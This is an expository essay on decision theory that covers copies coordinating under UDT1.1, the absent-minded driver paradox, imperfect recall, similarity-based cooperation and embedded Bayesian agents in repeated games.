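The participant answered with three conditions that don't assume which choices win. M must give definite predictions, correctly predict the payoff the agent actually receives, and correctly predict what would happen if someone directly changed one copy's output. Only two versions met all three conditions, and the copies choose differently under both. In each version, copy 1 correctly treats copy 2's output as fixed, and copy 2 does the same with copy 1's.

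Nesov still objected that M is supposed to be a general method for reasoning about programs. Copy 1 can't learn from the problem whether copy 2 will return A or B, so a good method would be uncertain. The participant accepted that whoever built the agent would need another rule to choose between the two remaining versions. This seems to concede much of Wei Dai's case, since under UDT1.1 the agent breaks the tie itself.

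A shared program makes the tie easy to break. If two agents with different code play the game, each has to guess how the other will order the options. One player said he would match A with 1 and B with 2, and trust the other player to think of the same thing. But if the experimenter labels the players ♠ and ♣, a bridge player might put spades first, while someone using alphabetical order would start with clubs. A player who tosses a coin wins half the time, for an average of $5.

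Choosing whole policies also doesn't settle what to do when the players want different things. Wei Dai described a game in which two players again get nothing if they make the same choice, but one gets 5 and the other 4 if they choose differently. He saw no principled way for them to decide who would get 5, and suggested that agents might need an explicit, fair procedure for merging their preferences.

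Comparing policies soon becomes impractical. Suppose an agent makes a yes-or-no observation and then picks one of two actions, and does this five times. It could face 62 different situations, depending on what it has seen so far, which gives it over four quintillion policies to compare. It also has to compare them at the start, when it knows least about the world.

### The button game

In the numbered-copies game, two policies tie for best, and UDT1.1 chooses between them. A participant in a later discussion offered two games to show that UDT1.1 does more than break such ties.

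In one game, two players sit in separate rooms, each with buttons marked 1 and 2. If both press 1, each wins $100, and if both press 2, each wins $200. They win nothing if they press different buttons. Both pressing 1 and both pressing 2 are Nash equilibria, but UDT1 can solve this game. Both players have made the same observation, so a player can prove that she gets $200 if everyone who has made that observation presses 2.

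In the other game, the experimenter tells each player which button to press, which may or may not be the same one. If both obey, each wins $500. If only one obeys, each wins $100, and if neither does, they get nothing. The only equilibrium is for both to obey, but a proof-based version of UDT1 can't find it. A player told to press 1 tries to prove what she will get if everyone told to press 1 does so. That depends on the other player, who may have been told to press 2, and she has assumed nothing about what someone told to press 2 would do. Under UDT1.1, she considers the policy of pressing whichever button she is told to press, proves that it pays $500, and follows it.

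Another participant replied that a player who uses probabilities does not have this problem. If the other player obeys with probability p, obeying is worth 500p + 100(1 − p) and disobeying is worth 100p, so she gains at least $100 by obeying, whatever p is. Even a follower of CDT would obey. The button game therefore shows a weakness in the version of UDT1 that uses proofs, but it may show nothing about a version that can weigh likelihoods. The participant who proposed the game agreed that the difference might become less clear in that setting, and said the only way to find out was to formalise the mathematical intuition that both theories depend on.

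### When an observation becomes part of the program

UDT1.1 has the agent set its input aside before choosing a policy. In Wei Dai's story, the agent hears its number before it hears the rules of the game, and one commenter wondered whether it might then be too late to set the number aside. An agent can easily ignore an irrelevant number, but the number might change what it wants. He imagined that the experimenter will destroy copy 1 if the letters match and copy 2 if they don't. One copy dies either way, so before hearing its number, an agent that cares equally about both copies has no reason to prefer any policy. Once it knows its number and cares only about its own survival, it wants to mismatch if it is copy 1 and to match if it is copy 2. The commenter said he would choose at random in that position, so that his copy couldn't take advantage of him.

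The reply was that the agent can store the number somewhere without reading it, choose a policy, and then read it. If reading the number would change the agent's preferences, it has all the more reason to choose first, because afterwards it might work against what it now wants. The agent's program is to choose a policy first and then apply it, so it doesn't need a precommitment to keep to the policy.

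The two eventually agreed that an agent's input is the information it hasn't yet received or processed, and that everything it has already taken in is part of its source code. On this view, the numbered copies run the same program as long as neither has taken in its number, and slightly different programs once both have. Information can therefore start as data and later become part of the program. This makes UDT1.1's advice depend on when the agent starts to deliberate, which is awkward for a person, since she can't turn what she already knows back into unprocessed input.

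### Copies that only usually match

Real people don't meet exact copies of themselves. Suppose instead that the other player's move matches Nora's with probability m, whichever move she makes. Under EDT, her options are worth:

Cooperate: 3m + 0(1 − m) = 3m

Defect: 1m + 5(1 − m) = 5 − 4m

Cooperating is better if m is above 5/7, or about 71%. The threshold depends on the payoffs. With Carlsmith's payoffs of $1,000,000 and $1,000, it is 50.05%, the same as in Newcomb's problem, as one would expect if Lewis is right that the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same problem.

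The match has to hold for each choice separately, as the predictor's accuracy does. If 90% of people defect and the laboratory pairs them at random, the players in a pair make the same move 82% of the time, but a cooperator's partner also cooperates only 10% of the time. Cooperating then yields 0.3 on average and defecting yields 1.4, so EDT recommends defecting.

Players' choices can match for both moves even if they don't share a program. Suppose half the population carries a gene that inclines people to cooperate, and 90% of carriers cooperate while 90% of non-carriers defect. The laboratory tests people's blood and pairs carriers with each other and non-carriers with each other. Then m is 82% for both moves, and people who cooperate average 2.46 while people who defect average 1.72. But Nora's decision doesn't change whom she is paired with. Defecting would average 4.6 and cooperating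 2.7 among carriers, compared with 1.4 and 0.3 among non-carriers. As with the blood-testing predictor, followers of CDT and FDT ignore the correlation and defect, while EDT appears to recommend cooperating unless Nora notices the gene's influence on her.

The laboratory could instead pair Nora 64% of the time with someone who runs her program, and otherwise with someone who tosses a coin. Then m is still 82%, and the averages are still 2.46 and 1.72. Here FDT recommends cooperating, because Nora's decision determines both moves in 64% of cases.

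More generally, let q be the probability that the other player runs Nora's program, and let g be the probability that the player cooperates if not. FDT recommends cooperating when

q > (1 + g) / (3 + g)

With a coin toss, q has to be above 3/7. Unrelated choices affect which option is better here, unlike the predictor's unrelated guesses in Newcomb's problem, because defecting gains Nora 2 against someone who cooperates and only 1 against someone who defects. So q has to be above one half if everyone else cooperates, but only above one third if everyone else defects.

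Soares handles imperfect predictors in much the same way, by splitting the problem into a case where the predictor has reasoned correctly about the agent and a case where it has made a mistake unrelated to what the agent does. Soares claims that the main decision theories agree on how to combine the cases, so any disagreement between them must already appear when the predictor is perfect. Carlsmith doubted that a predictor that is right some percentage of the time can always be treated as such a mixture, and Soares agreed that it can't. In the blood-test pairing, for example, players match 82% of the time, but none of those matches has to involve a shared program.

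Small differences between copies needn't matter. Carlsmith imagines giving one copy a blue hat and the other a red one, or changing one copy's values so that the two want different things. He would still cooperate if their choices remained closely enough linked. He is less sure about a copy that sees a light showing that the other has already chosen. Some people defect when they know that the other player has already moved, so the light might break the link between the choices of a copy that sees it and one that doesn't.

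He also concedes that the feeling of control fades quickly with imperfect copies. If two slightly different people played for fun, choosing on a whim each time, their moves would soon stop matching. He thinks this doesn't weaken the case for cooperating when real money is at stake, as long as their moves match when they have a serious reason to choose well.

### Agents that see only how alike they are

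Nora can apply these thresholds only if she knows how likely the other player is to match her. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022) studied agents that learn a single number indicating how different they are from each other. Two people, called principals, each submit a policy, which is a program that takes this number as data and returns a move on their behalf.

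Their main example uses the usual payoffs, except that a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5. Each principal chooses a threshold, and her agent cooperates if the number it sees is no higher than that threshold. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus noise, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, separately for each agent. With thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75, the gap is 0.25, so the agent with the lower threshold cooperates a quarter of the time and the other half the time.

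If both principals choose a threshold of 1, both agents always cooperate, and neither principal can gain by changing her own threshold. If one lowers hers to 0.9, her agent defects 20% of the time, which by itself would help her. But the change also makes the agents less alike, so the other agent defects 10% of the time, and her average payoff falls from 3 to 2.9. If a lone defector got the usual 5, however, the same change would raise her average to 3.08, and thresholds of 1 would no longer be an equilibrium. With the payoffs in the example, there are also equilibria in which both agents always defect.

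A principal can accept CDT and still cooperate in this way. Her choice of threshold changes the number that the other agent sees, so she is playing an ordinary game. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that this lets them avoid the philosophical dispute about what an agent should do when it faces a copy. The dispute returns if the agent can reconsider after seeing the number, because it can no longer affect what the other agent sees, and under CDT it would defect.

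They prove that, with a suitable measure of difference, players can reach any outcome in which each gets at least what she could guarantee herself against a hostile opponent. These outcomes include lopsided ones, such as one player always cooperating while the other cooperates two-thirds of the time. The measure that supports this lopsided outcome is odd, because it counts two different policies as alike but a policy and its exact copy as different. For a class of symmetric games that includes their prisoner's dilemma, they show that more natural measures lead to equal payoffs in the best equilibrium. Among other requirements, a policy must never be closer to another policy than to its own copy under such a measure. The main idea of the proof is that a player getting less than the other could do better by submitting a copy of the other's policy.

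They also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way. They built a harder prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperating and defecting each require a complicated pattern of outputs. Mutual cooperation scored −1 and mutual defection −5. The networks received a noisy measure of how much their outputs differed, and took turns learning the best response to each other. In 26 runs starting from random networks, the networks generally ended up defecting, with an average score of −5.26.

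In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against both a copy of itself and randomly generated opponents. Each network learned to cooperate when the measured difference was small and to defect as the difference grew. The networks then went through the same rounds of learning against each other, and 26 of the 28 pairs settled into partial cooperation. The average score over all 28 runs was −2.77, and the two players in a pair usually scored almost the same.

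The networks cooperated almost fully after the first stage, but somewhat less once they started learning from each other. Oesterheld and colleagues also warn that learning to tell a copy from a random network may not prepare an agent for an opponent that has been trained to win. The agent might cooperate with opponents that aren't similar enough to be relied on.

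## The driver who cannot tell two junctions apart

A program can also run twice in one body, if the agent forgets the first run before the second begins. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a man in a bar who is planning his drive home. To get home, which is worth 4 to him, he has to leave the highway at the second junction. Leaving at the first takes him to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he drives past both, he has to spend the night in a motel, worth 1. The junctions look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. He knows all this before he sets off.

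Imperfect recall means losing information one used to have. As Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* points out, the link between the driver's two decisions comes only from his poor memory, so the case needs no predictor and no copying machine. Wei Dai's numbered copies had different inputs and could choose differently, but the driver's program gets the same input at both junctions. If it always returns the same answer, he never reaches home. He gets 0 if that answer is "leave", because he leaves at the first junction, and 1 if it is "continue".

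The driver can sometimes get home by tossing a coin at each junction. Half the time he leaves at the first, a quarter of the time he gets home, and a quarter of the time he reaches the motel, for an average payoff of 1.25. Tossing a single coin in the bar to choose between always exiting and always continuing doesn't help, because those strategies pay 0 and 1, for an average of 0.5. Piccione and Rubinstein show that randomising at the moment of choice can beat every fixed strategy only if the agent may pass two indistinguishable decision points on one path.

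Wei Dai's post *The Absent-Minded Driver* represents the trip as a short program that runs the driver's code once for each junction, with a new random string as input each time. The two runs receive different data, but the strings carry no information about which junction is which.

### The plan made in the bar

Let p be the probability that the driver continues at any junction he reaches. In the bar, the trip is worth

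(1 − p) · 0 + p(1 − p) · 4 + p² · 1 = 4p − 3p²

The slope of this expression, 4 − 6p, is zero when p = 2/3, which gives the trip an expected payoff of 4/3. Over 900 trips, he would on average end up in the disastrous area 300 times, at home 200 times and at the motel 400 times.

The program here is the driver's whole rule, which he treats as fixed at both junctions at once, and the roads and payoffs are data. He doesn't need a belief about which junction he is at, because he evaluates complete trips.

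### Reconsidering at a junction

Now he has reached a junction and thinks again. Let α be the probability that it is the first. On 900 trips he would reach the first junction 900 times and the second 600 times, so if he has been following the plan, α is 900/1,500, or 3/5. Suppose he can adopt a new p for this junction and any later one. He then expects

α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)[4(1 − p) + p]

because at the second junction he can only get 4 or 1. With α held fixed, this is greatest at

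p = (7α − 3) / 6α

When α is 3/5, the best p is 1/3. The driver expects 1.8 from switching to it and 1.6 from keeping to the plan, so he wants to switch. Piccione and Rubinstein find this paradoxical because he knew in the bar that he would reach a junction, and he still wants the same things.

The new rule doesn't last either. If he had been continuing with probability 1/3, α would be 3/4, and the best p would be 1/2. To find a rule he would have no wish to change, we have to let α match the rule he is already following. The second junction comes up p times for every time the first does, so α = 1/(1 + p), and substituting this gives

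p = [7 − 3(1 + p)] / 6 = (4 − 3p) / 6

which is solved by p = 4/9. Judged from the bar, that rule is worth 32/27, or about 1.19, which is less than the plan.

In this calculation, the driver treats what he does here and at any later junction as the program he is choosing, and α as fixed data. But α depends on how likely he was to drive past the first junction, and the same program, given the same input, determined that too. So he treats the program's output as his to choose at the second junction but as already fixed at the first. A driver who would switch to 1/3 now would also have switched at the first junction, and if he switches every time he averages 1 per trip, not 1.8. Piccione and Rubinstein come close to this diagnosis in their closing remarks. Leonard Savage's standard theory of choice requires the states of the world to be independent of the act, but whether the driver is at the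 second junction depends on the act.

They also notice that the driver's reasoning goes in a circle if he can't randomise. If he planned always to continue, he thinks he is equally likely to be at either junction, so he should leave, for an expected payoff of 2. But if he is a driver who leaves, he would have left at the first junction. So he must be at the first junction now, and he should continue.

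Holding α fixed seems right in one situation. Suppose the driver has just found a way to bind his later self, such as tying a string around his finger, and is sure he hadn't thought of it before. Then he can change the later run without changing the earlier one. This can't happen in the original story, because whatever occurs to him at one junction also occurs to him at the other.

Joseph Halpern proposed that the driver reconsiders only at the first junction he reaches, which makes α equal to 1 and restores the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) find this assumption hard to justify in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, a reply to their commentators. If the driver wants to change his plan, that might be a sign that he is at the first junction, since he would have changed it at the first opportunity. But a driver who reconsiders and decides to keep his plan has no such sign.

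### Taking the other junction as given

In *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), Aumann, Hart and Perry deny that there is any paradox. In their view, the driver at a junction controls only what he does there, but he knows that he will reason the same way at the other junction. He should therefore look for a rule that he wouldn't want to break at one junction while following it at the other.

Let p be his chance of continuing here and q his chance of continuing at the other junction. If this is the first, he expects p(4 − 3q), and if it is the second, he expects 4 − 3p. The first has probability 1/(1 + q), so altogether he expects

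[p(4 − 3q) + q(4 − 3p)] / (1 + q) = (4p + 4q − 6pq) / (1 + q)

His expected payoff changes at a rate of (4 − 6q)/(1 + q) as p rises. If q is below 2/3, he should continue with probability 1, and if q is above 2/3, he should leave with probability 1. If q is exactly 2/3, every p gives an expected payoff of 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from 2/3. This is true of no other rule. Only the present act is now program, while q and α are data. The calculation is consistent because neither q nor α depends on p.

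Itzhak Gilboa reached the same answer by treating the driver as two agents. In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, he argues that one can and should describe decision problems so that nobody faces two indistinguishable choices on the same path. In his version, each agent is equally likely to be the one at the first junction, and each takes the other's behaviour as given. If both must use the same rule, the only equilibrium is to continue with probability 2/3. If their rules can differ, there is another equilibrium in which one agent always leaves and the other always continues. Half the time the one who leaves comes first and they get 0, and otherwise they get 4, for an average of 2. Piccione and Rubinstein object that the driver can't achieve this, and they doubt that anyone in his position would think of himself as two people.

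Piccione and Rubinstein disagree with Aumann and colleagues about how much a driver at one junction controls. Aumann and colleagues thought that he could determine what happens at the other junction only through a mysterious psychic process. Piccione and Rubinstein replied that it is equally mysterious for him to regard a change of mind as a single event, with no bearing on what he will do when exactly the same circumstances come up again.

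They added a version in which the driver consults a program at each junction that computes the rational rule. He then types Y to follow the rule or N to replace the program with one that continues with some probability p\* from then on. For example, if the rule is 2/3 and he assumes that he typed Y at any earlier junction, he will prefer N when p\* is 1/3. The only rule that he would never replace is 4/9. They concede that one could easily devise a test that 4/9 fails, and asking him in the bar is an obvious one. They say that one plainly ought to commit to the original plan, but they leave the paradox unresolved.

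Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, finds Aumann and colleagues' solution unsatisfying for another reason. If the driver is certain that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other junction, all his options at this one are equally good. But he should be just as indifferent at the other junction, so it is unclear how he can be certain that he would pick 2/3 there.

The solution also gives no answer when the driver can't randomise. If his plan is always to continue, leaving once is worth 2 and continuing only 1. If his plan is always to leave, he must be at the first junction, where continuing once would get him 4. Aumann and colleagues didn't find this case particularly interesting, but Piccione and Rubinstein think the paradox is strongest here.

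### Beliefs about which run this is

Even a driver who keeps to the plan seems to gain something by setting off, since the plan is worth 4/3 in the bar and 1.6 at a junction. The difference comes from averaging over junctions instead of trips. On 900 trips he reaches 1,500 junctions and earns 1,200 in total. Only the 600 trips that reach both junctions can earn anything, so averaging over junctions counts all the earnings twice, which gives 2,400/1,500, or 1.6.

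Weighting each possibility by how often he would be in it is called thirding. The name comes from the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a woman wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and can't remember any earlier waking. When she wakes, thirders give heads a probability of 1/3 and halfers give it 1/2. A halfer in the car keeps the probabilities he gave to whole trips while in the bar, and splits each trip's probability equally between the junctions on it. If p is 2/3, he gives the first junction a probability of 2/3 instead of the thirder's 3/5, and still expects a payoff of 4/3.

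Which rule is stable depends on how these beliefs are combined with a theory of choice. Under EDT, choosing p here is evidence that he chooses p at the other junction too, so a thirder expects

(8p − 6p²) / (1 + p)

This is greatest when p is about 0.53. The driver then expects 1.67, but over many trips he averages only 1.28. He has maximised his average per junction partly by reaching fewer junctions.

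Schwarz shows that a halfer who follows EDT gets back the formula from the bar, 4p − 3p², and so keeps to the plan, but only if he reasons as a halfer throughout. One commenter on Wei Dai's post changed only the probability of being at the first junction, to 1 − p/2, and got a best p of about 0.58. The driver must also revise the probability that he continues given that he is at the first junction. When p is 2/3, that probability is only 1/2, because it excludes the cases in which he is already at the second.

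Under CDT it is thirding that preserves the plan. If the driver follows the plan but thinks as a halfer about where he is, continuing once looks worth 5/3 and leaving only 4/3, so he departs from it. These are the stable probabilities of continuing, with their average payoffs per trip:

| | Thirding | Halving |
|---|---|---|
| EDT (both junctions change together) | 0.53, worth 1.28 | 2/3, worth 1.33 |
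| CDT (only this junction changes) | 2/3, worth 1.33 | 0.74, worth 1.32 |

The same pairing explains a bet that Piccione and Rubinstein use against halving. A coin decides whether a man passes one junction or two that he can't tell apart. At each junction, somebody offers him a bet that wins $1.10 if there is only one junction and loses $1 if there are two. A halfer who looks at one bet at a time expects to gain 5 cents and accepts. But if there are two junctions he accepts twice, so he loses 45 cents on average. Under EDT he would refuse, because he would take accepting at one junction to mean accepting at both. A thirder would refuse even when looking at one bet at a time.

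Milano and Perea (2024), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, defend driving on with probability 0.53 at each junction. Contrary to the common assumption, they argue that the driver learns something when he sees a junction, because he can then rule out having already turned off at the first. They also argue that only a driver who follows their rule is safe from a series of bets, offered at different times, that together guarantee a loss. But their driver ends up in the disastrous area on about 47% of his trips, compared with 33% under the plan, and his trips are worth 1.28 on average when they could be worth 1.33. Someone who wants good trips seems to have little reason to care about his average per junction.

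### When a stable rule is worse than the plan

The approach of Aumann and colleagues gives the right answer for the driver because two slopes are zero at the same probability. When the driver plans at the bar, a small increase in p changes the value of the trip at a rate of 4 − 6p. At a junction, with the probability q of continuing at the other junction taken as given, the rate is 4 − 6q divided by 1 + q, the average number of junctions per trip. Both rates are zero at 2/3.

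Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, prove that this holds for any single agent with imperfect recall. A rule is stable under CDT with thirding exactly when it meets the standard first-order conditions for a best plan, meaning that no small change to the rule improves it to first order. The best plan always meets these conditions, but so can a rule that is only a local maximum, or even a minimum.

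Suppose we change the driver's payoffs, so that leaving at the first junction is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 3. His best plan is to continue every time. But if he expects himself always to leave, he must be at the first junction, and if he continued just this once, he would leave at the second and get 0. Always leaving is therefore stable, and he gets 1 when he could have had 3. His mistake is to hold his choice at the other junction fixed, when he can only do better by changing both choices. An EDT driver compares leaving at both junctions with continuing at both, so he continues.

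Wei Dai had made a similar complaint. Several rules can pass the test that Aumann and colleagues propose, and only one of them may be the best plan. He asked why the driver shouldn't remember the plan or work it out again at each junction, as UDT recommends.

EDT with halving can also get stuck, if the agent faces more than one kind of decision. Tewolde and colleagues describe an agent that chooses left, centre or right, and may have to do so twice without knowing which time it is. It then picks X or Y without remembering how it got there. It gets 5 for going left, then right, then picking X. It gets 1 for going right immediately and then picking Y, and nothing otherwise. Three of its possible rules are:

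| Rule | Average payoff | Stable under EDT with halving | Stable under CDT with thirding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right with equal chance, then X | 5/4 | Yes | Yes |
| Always right, then Y | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Always centre, then X | 0 | No | Yes |

An agent that always goes to the centre needs two changes to earn anything, first to left and then to right. Under CDT it considers only one change at a time, so it keeps going to the centre. Under EDT it can change its rule for both choices of direction at once. But changing from the second rule to the first also requires switching from Y to X, and the EDT agent in this analysis treats its behaviour at the other kind of decision as data.

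Letting a choice of one kind count as evidence about choices of another kind creates a different problem. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017) considers a woman who wakes in white rooms and black rooms. If her decision in a white room changes her beliefs about what she does in black ones, someone can offer her bets that she will accept and that lose her money overall. She could avoid this by keeping the two sets of beliefs separate, but that seems unreasonable if a brain scan has shown that the colour of the room doesn't influence how she decides.

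The best plan may be too hard to find. Tewolde and colleagues show that finding it is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. An agent can instead look for a rule that is stable under CDT with thirding by repeatedly making small improvements, although they show that this can also be slow. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) states that such rules also exist in games with several players, where an ordinary Nash equilibrium may not exist.

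The guarantee that the best plan is stable assumes that the agent's decision points fall into separate groups, with the points in each group looking alike. This assumption can fail. For example, a driver might recognise the first junction when he reaches it but be unsure at the second which one he is at. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board drops the assumption and constructs a case in which the best plan is not stable. He also shows that an agent with more information can do worse than one with less.

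The guarantee extends beyond exact repetitions of one program. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* applies it to a predictor in Newcomb's problem that is right 75% of the time. Such a predictor could toss a coin to decide whether to simulate the agent or guess at random. The agent then runs either once or twice, like Sleeping Beauty, and if it uses thirding, it assigns a one-third chance to being the simulation. That is enough reason to take one box, even under CDT. The same approach works whenever other parts of the world respond smoothly to changes in the agent's rule. If a slight change in the rule can make their behaviour jump, then in some cases no reasonable beliefs about which run the agent is in will reconcile CDT with the best plan.

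## Repeated games against an opponent known only from its moves

Players in a repeated game face the same decision many times and remember every round, unlike the absent-minded driver, who faces his decision twice and forgets the first time. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which the commenter in the 2009 thread gave as an example, a player's program is the complete strategy she fixes before play, and her data are the moves both players have made so far.

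Suppose Nora plays ten rounds. There are four possible histories before round two and 262,144 before round ten, and her strategy has to give a move for every one of them. Her opponent's strategy is much easier to state. It is tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying whatever Nora did in the round before. Three of her strategies lead to these totals:

| Nora's strategy | Nora's total | Opponent's total |
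|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 | 9 |
| Always cooperate | 10 × 3 = 30 | 30 |
| Cooperate nine times, then defect | 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 | 27 |

Nora can't do better than 32. If she defects before the last round, she gains 2 at once but loses at least 3 later, because tit-for-tat defects in the round after she does.

### Reasoning back from the last round

A player who uses backward induction starts with the last round. Nothing follows round ten, so Nora earns more by defecting there, whatever her opponent does. If both players see this, both will defect in round ten regardless of what happened earlier. A move in round nine then can't affect round ten, so both should defect in round nine as well. The same argument applies to round eight, and so on back to round one. Both players defect ten times and earn 10 each, when they could have earned 30 each.

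At every step of this argument, the player decides one round afresh and treats the later rounds as data that stay the same whatever she does now. That assumption causes the trouble, not deciding one round at a time. If Nora knows that her opponent plays tit-for-tat, she knows that its next move depends on what she does now, so she can work backwards and still cooperate. Cooperating in round nine earns her 3, then 5 in round ten, while defecting earns her 5, then 1.

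Two players who each treat the other's strategy as data can't sustain cooperation by choosing whole strategies in advance. Suppose both plan to play tit-for-tat for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, which would earn them 28 each. A player who expects this from her opponent can earn 30 by defecting from round nine on. If both do that, they get 26 each, and either could get 28 by defecting from round eight on. The process ends only when both defect from the start, and every Nash equilibrium of the ten-round game leads to ten rounds of mutual defection.

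### The endless game

Backward induction can't begin if there is no last round. Suppose the game goes on forever and each round counts δ times as much as the one before, perhaps because δ is the chance that there will be another round. Nora's opponent cooperates until she defects once, and then defects forever. Her two main options are worth:

Always cooperate: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)

Defect from now on: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

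Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if δ is at least 1/2, meaning the next round counts at least half as much as this one. If δ is 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14, the same as the totals for constant cooperation and constant defection against tit-for-tat over ten rounds. Tit-for-tat is a weaker deterrent because it cooperates again as soon as Nora has cooperated for a round. She could alternate between defecting and cooperating, earning 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which earns more than steady cooperation if δ is below 2/3.

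The threat of permanent defection is credible because defecting forever is the best reply to somebody who does the same. If the threat works, the opponent never carries it out. Nora keeps cooperating because of how his program would respond to a defection that never happens. But an endless game doesn't guarantee cooperation, since two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, whatever δ is. Some writers treat a person's recurring temptations as a game of this kind among her successive choices.

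### Learning the opponent's rule

Nora usually sees only her opponent's moves and has to infer the rule behind them. Suppose she thinks her opponent in the ten-round game either plays tit-for-tat or always defects. She can defect in round one and watch. If he defects too, she keeps defecting and earns 10, which is the most she can get from him. If he cooperates, she can cooperate from round two through round nine and defect in round ten. She gets 0 in round two but 31 in total. But an opponent who punishes one defection with permanent defection also cooperates in round one, and against him her test would leave her with 14 at most.

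Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players of endlessly repeated games who use Bayes' rule to update their beliefs about each other's strategies. Each player starts with a list of strategies that the other might be following and gives each a weight. After every round, she raises the weight of strategies that made the observed move likely and lowers the weight of the others. She always plays the best reply to her current beliefs. In 1993, Kalai and Lehrer proved that such players come to predict the course of play accurately if their beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give some weight, however small, to the strategies actually in use. Under the same condition, the players' behaviour also comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

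A simple case shows why a little weight on the true strategy is enough. Suppose Nora gives equal weight to 1,000 deterministic strategies, including the one her opponent is using, and always predicts the move that most of the remaining strategies would make. Whenever she is wrong, she can discard at least half of them. She never discards the true strategy, so she can be wrong at most nine times, however long the game lasts. This limit holds even if the opponent changes his behaviour over time, as long as some strategy on her list describes the change.

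A player learns how her opponent acts only in situations that arise. Two players might cooperate forever, each wrongly believing that the other would punish a defection with permanent defection, and neither would find out. Kalai and Lehrer showed that in a repeated game where all players know their own payoffs and see every move, some Nash equilibrium always produces the same moves as play based on such mistaken beliefs. In this example, it is the equilibrium in which both players really would punish a defection.

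The grain of truth is hard to guarantee because each player's strategy depends on her beliefs about the other's. If Nora has 1,000 strategies on her list, her own strategy is to keep track of all 1,000 weights and play the best reply, and her opponent's list may not include a strategy that complex. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes how adding it can create the same problem for Nora. The opponent's beliefs change, so his best reply may change too, and the new reply may be missing from her list. Adding it there changes her beliefs, so her best reply may change and again be missing from his list. To avoid this, the players need lists that already contain the best replies to beliefs based on those lists.

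Roughly, John Nachbar showed in 1997 that in many repeated games, players whose beliefs are broad and even-handed enough can't both learn to predict every strategy they consider and have best replies among those strategies. Considering every strategy a computer could follow doesn't solve the problem, since no computer can work out the best reply to beliefs that broad.

### Agents that predict their own moves

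Kalai and Lehrer's players learn about each other only from each other's moves. In other models, each player also has a forecast of her own behaviour, separate from her forecast of the others. In *On multiagent online problems with predictions* (Istrate, Bonchiş and Bogdan, 2025), skiers can rent equipment each day or pool their money for a permanent group licence. Each has one forecast of how long she will keep skiing and another of what the others will pledge. If her forecast of the others is as bad as possible, even a perfect forecast of her own behaviour doesn't improve the best guarantee she can get on her costs.

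Meulemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, study agents for which the two kinds of forecast are connected. They distinguish environments from universes. An environment gives the probability of each observation, given the history so far and the agent's latest act. A universe also gives the probability of each act, so it describes the agent together with everything around it. An ordinary Bayesian agent has beliefs about environments and revises them when it observes something. An embedded Bayesian agent has beliefs about universes and also revises them in light of its own acts. If w(λ | h) is the weight of universe λ after history h, then supposing the act a changes the weight to

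w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) · λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

where λ(a | h) is the probability of the act in that universe and ρ(a | h) is the weighted average of this probability over all universes. Universes in which the agent was likely to perform the act gain weight.

An example adapted from the paper's appendix shows the difference this makes in one round of the prisoner's dilemma. There are two equally likely universes. Each player cooperates with probability 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other, and within either universe the players choose independently. An agent that ignores what its own action reveals about which universe it is in expects the other player to cooperate half the time, so it values cooperating at 1.5 and defecting at 3. An embedded agent that supposes it cooperates becomes 90% confident that it is in the cooperative universe, and expects the other player to cooperate with probability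 0.82. If it supposes that it defects, this probability falls to 0.18. It therefore values cooperating at 2.46 and defecting at 1.72.

The two players' moves are connected only through the agent's uncertainty about which universe it is in. Within each universe, neither move influences the other. The agent still chooses its move, but it also treats that move as data about the other player.

Meulemans and colleagues call such a connection functional similarity. For a universe λ made up of the agent's policy π and an environment ν, which includes the other players, they measure it as

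log [w(λ) / (w(π) · w(ν))]

The similarity is zero if the policy and the environment are independent. In the example, each universe has a weight of 1/2 but would have a weight of 1/4 if the policy and the environment were independent, so the similarity is log 2, or one bit.

They expect such similarities to be common. AI systems may be built from the same model, animals share genes, and unrelated agents may find the same solution to a problem. They also argue from Occam's razor. If one player's program takes 1,000 bits to describe, a universe with two unrelated programs of that length takes about 2,000, but a universe with two copies takes little more than 1,000. An agent that gives more weight to shorter descriptions will therefore favour universes where other agents resemble it. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the standard prior of this kind, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff, always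 connects the agent's policy with its environment.

The ideal agent that Meulemans and colleagues describe chooses its whole policy from now on. They also study agents that plan only a fixed number of acts and predict the rest of their own behaviour. As in backward induction, such an agent treats its later acts as data, but its predictions of them can depend on what it does now. Meulemans and colleagues construct a case in which this agent never comes to plan as well as the ideal agent, even though it learns to predict better choices as it gets better at choosing, and its beliefs contain a grain of truth.

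### Embedded equilibria

Meulemans and colleagues define two alternatives to Nash equilibrium for players who think their actions reveal something about each other. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each player's policy is the best one given what she thinks her actions reveal, and her predictions match how the game actually goes. An embedded equilibrium also requires the players to agree on what each action would reveal, including actions nobody takes.

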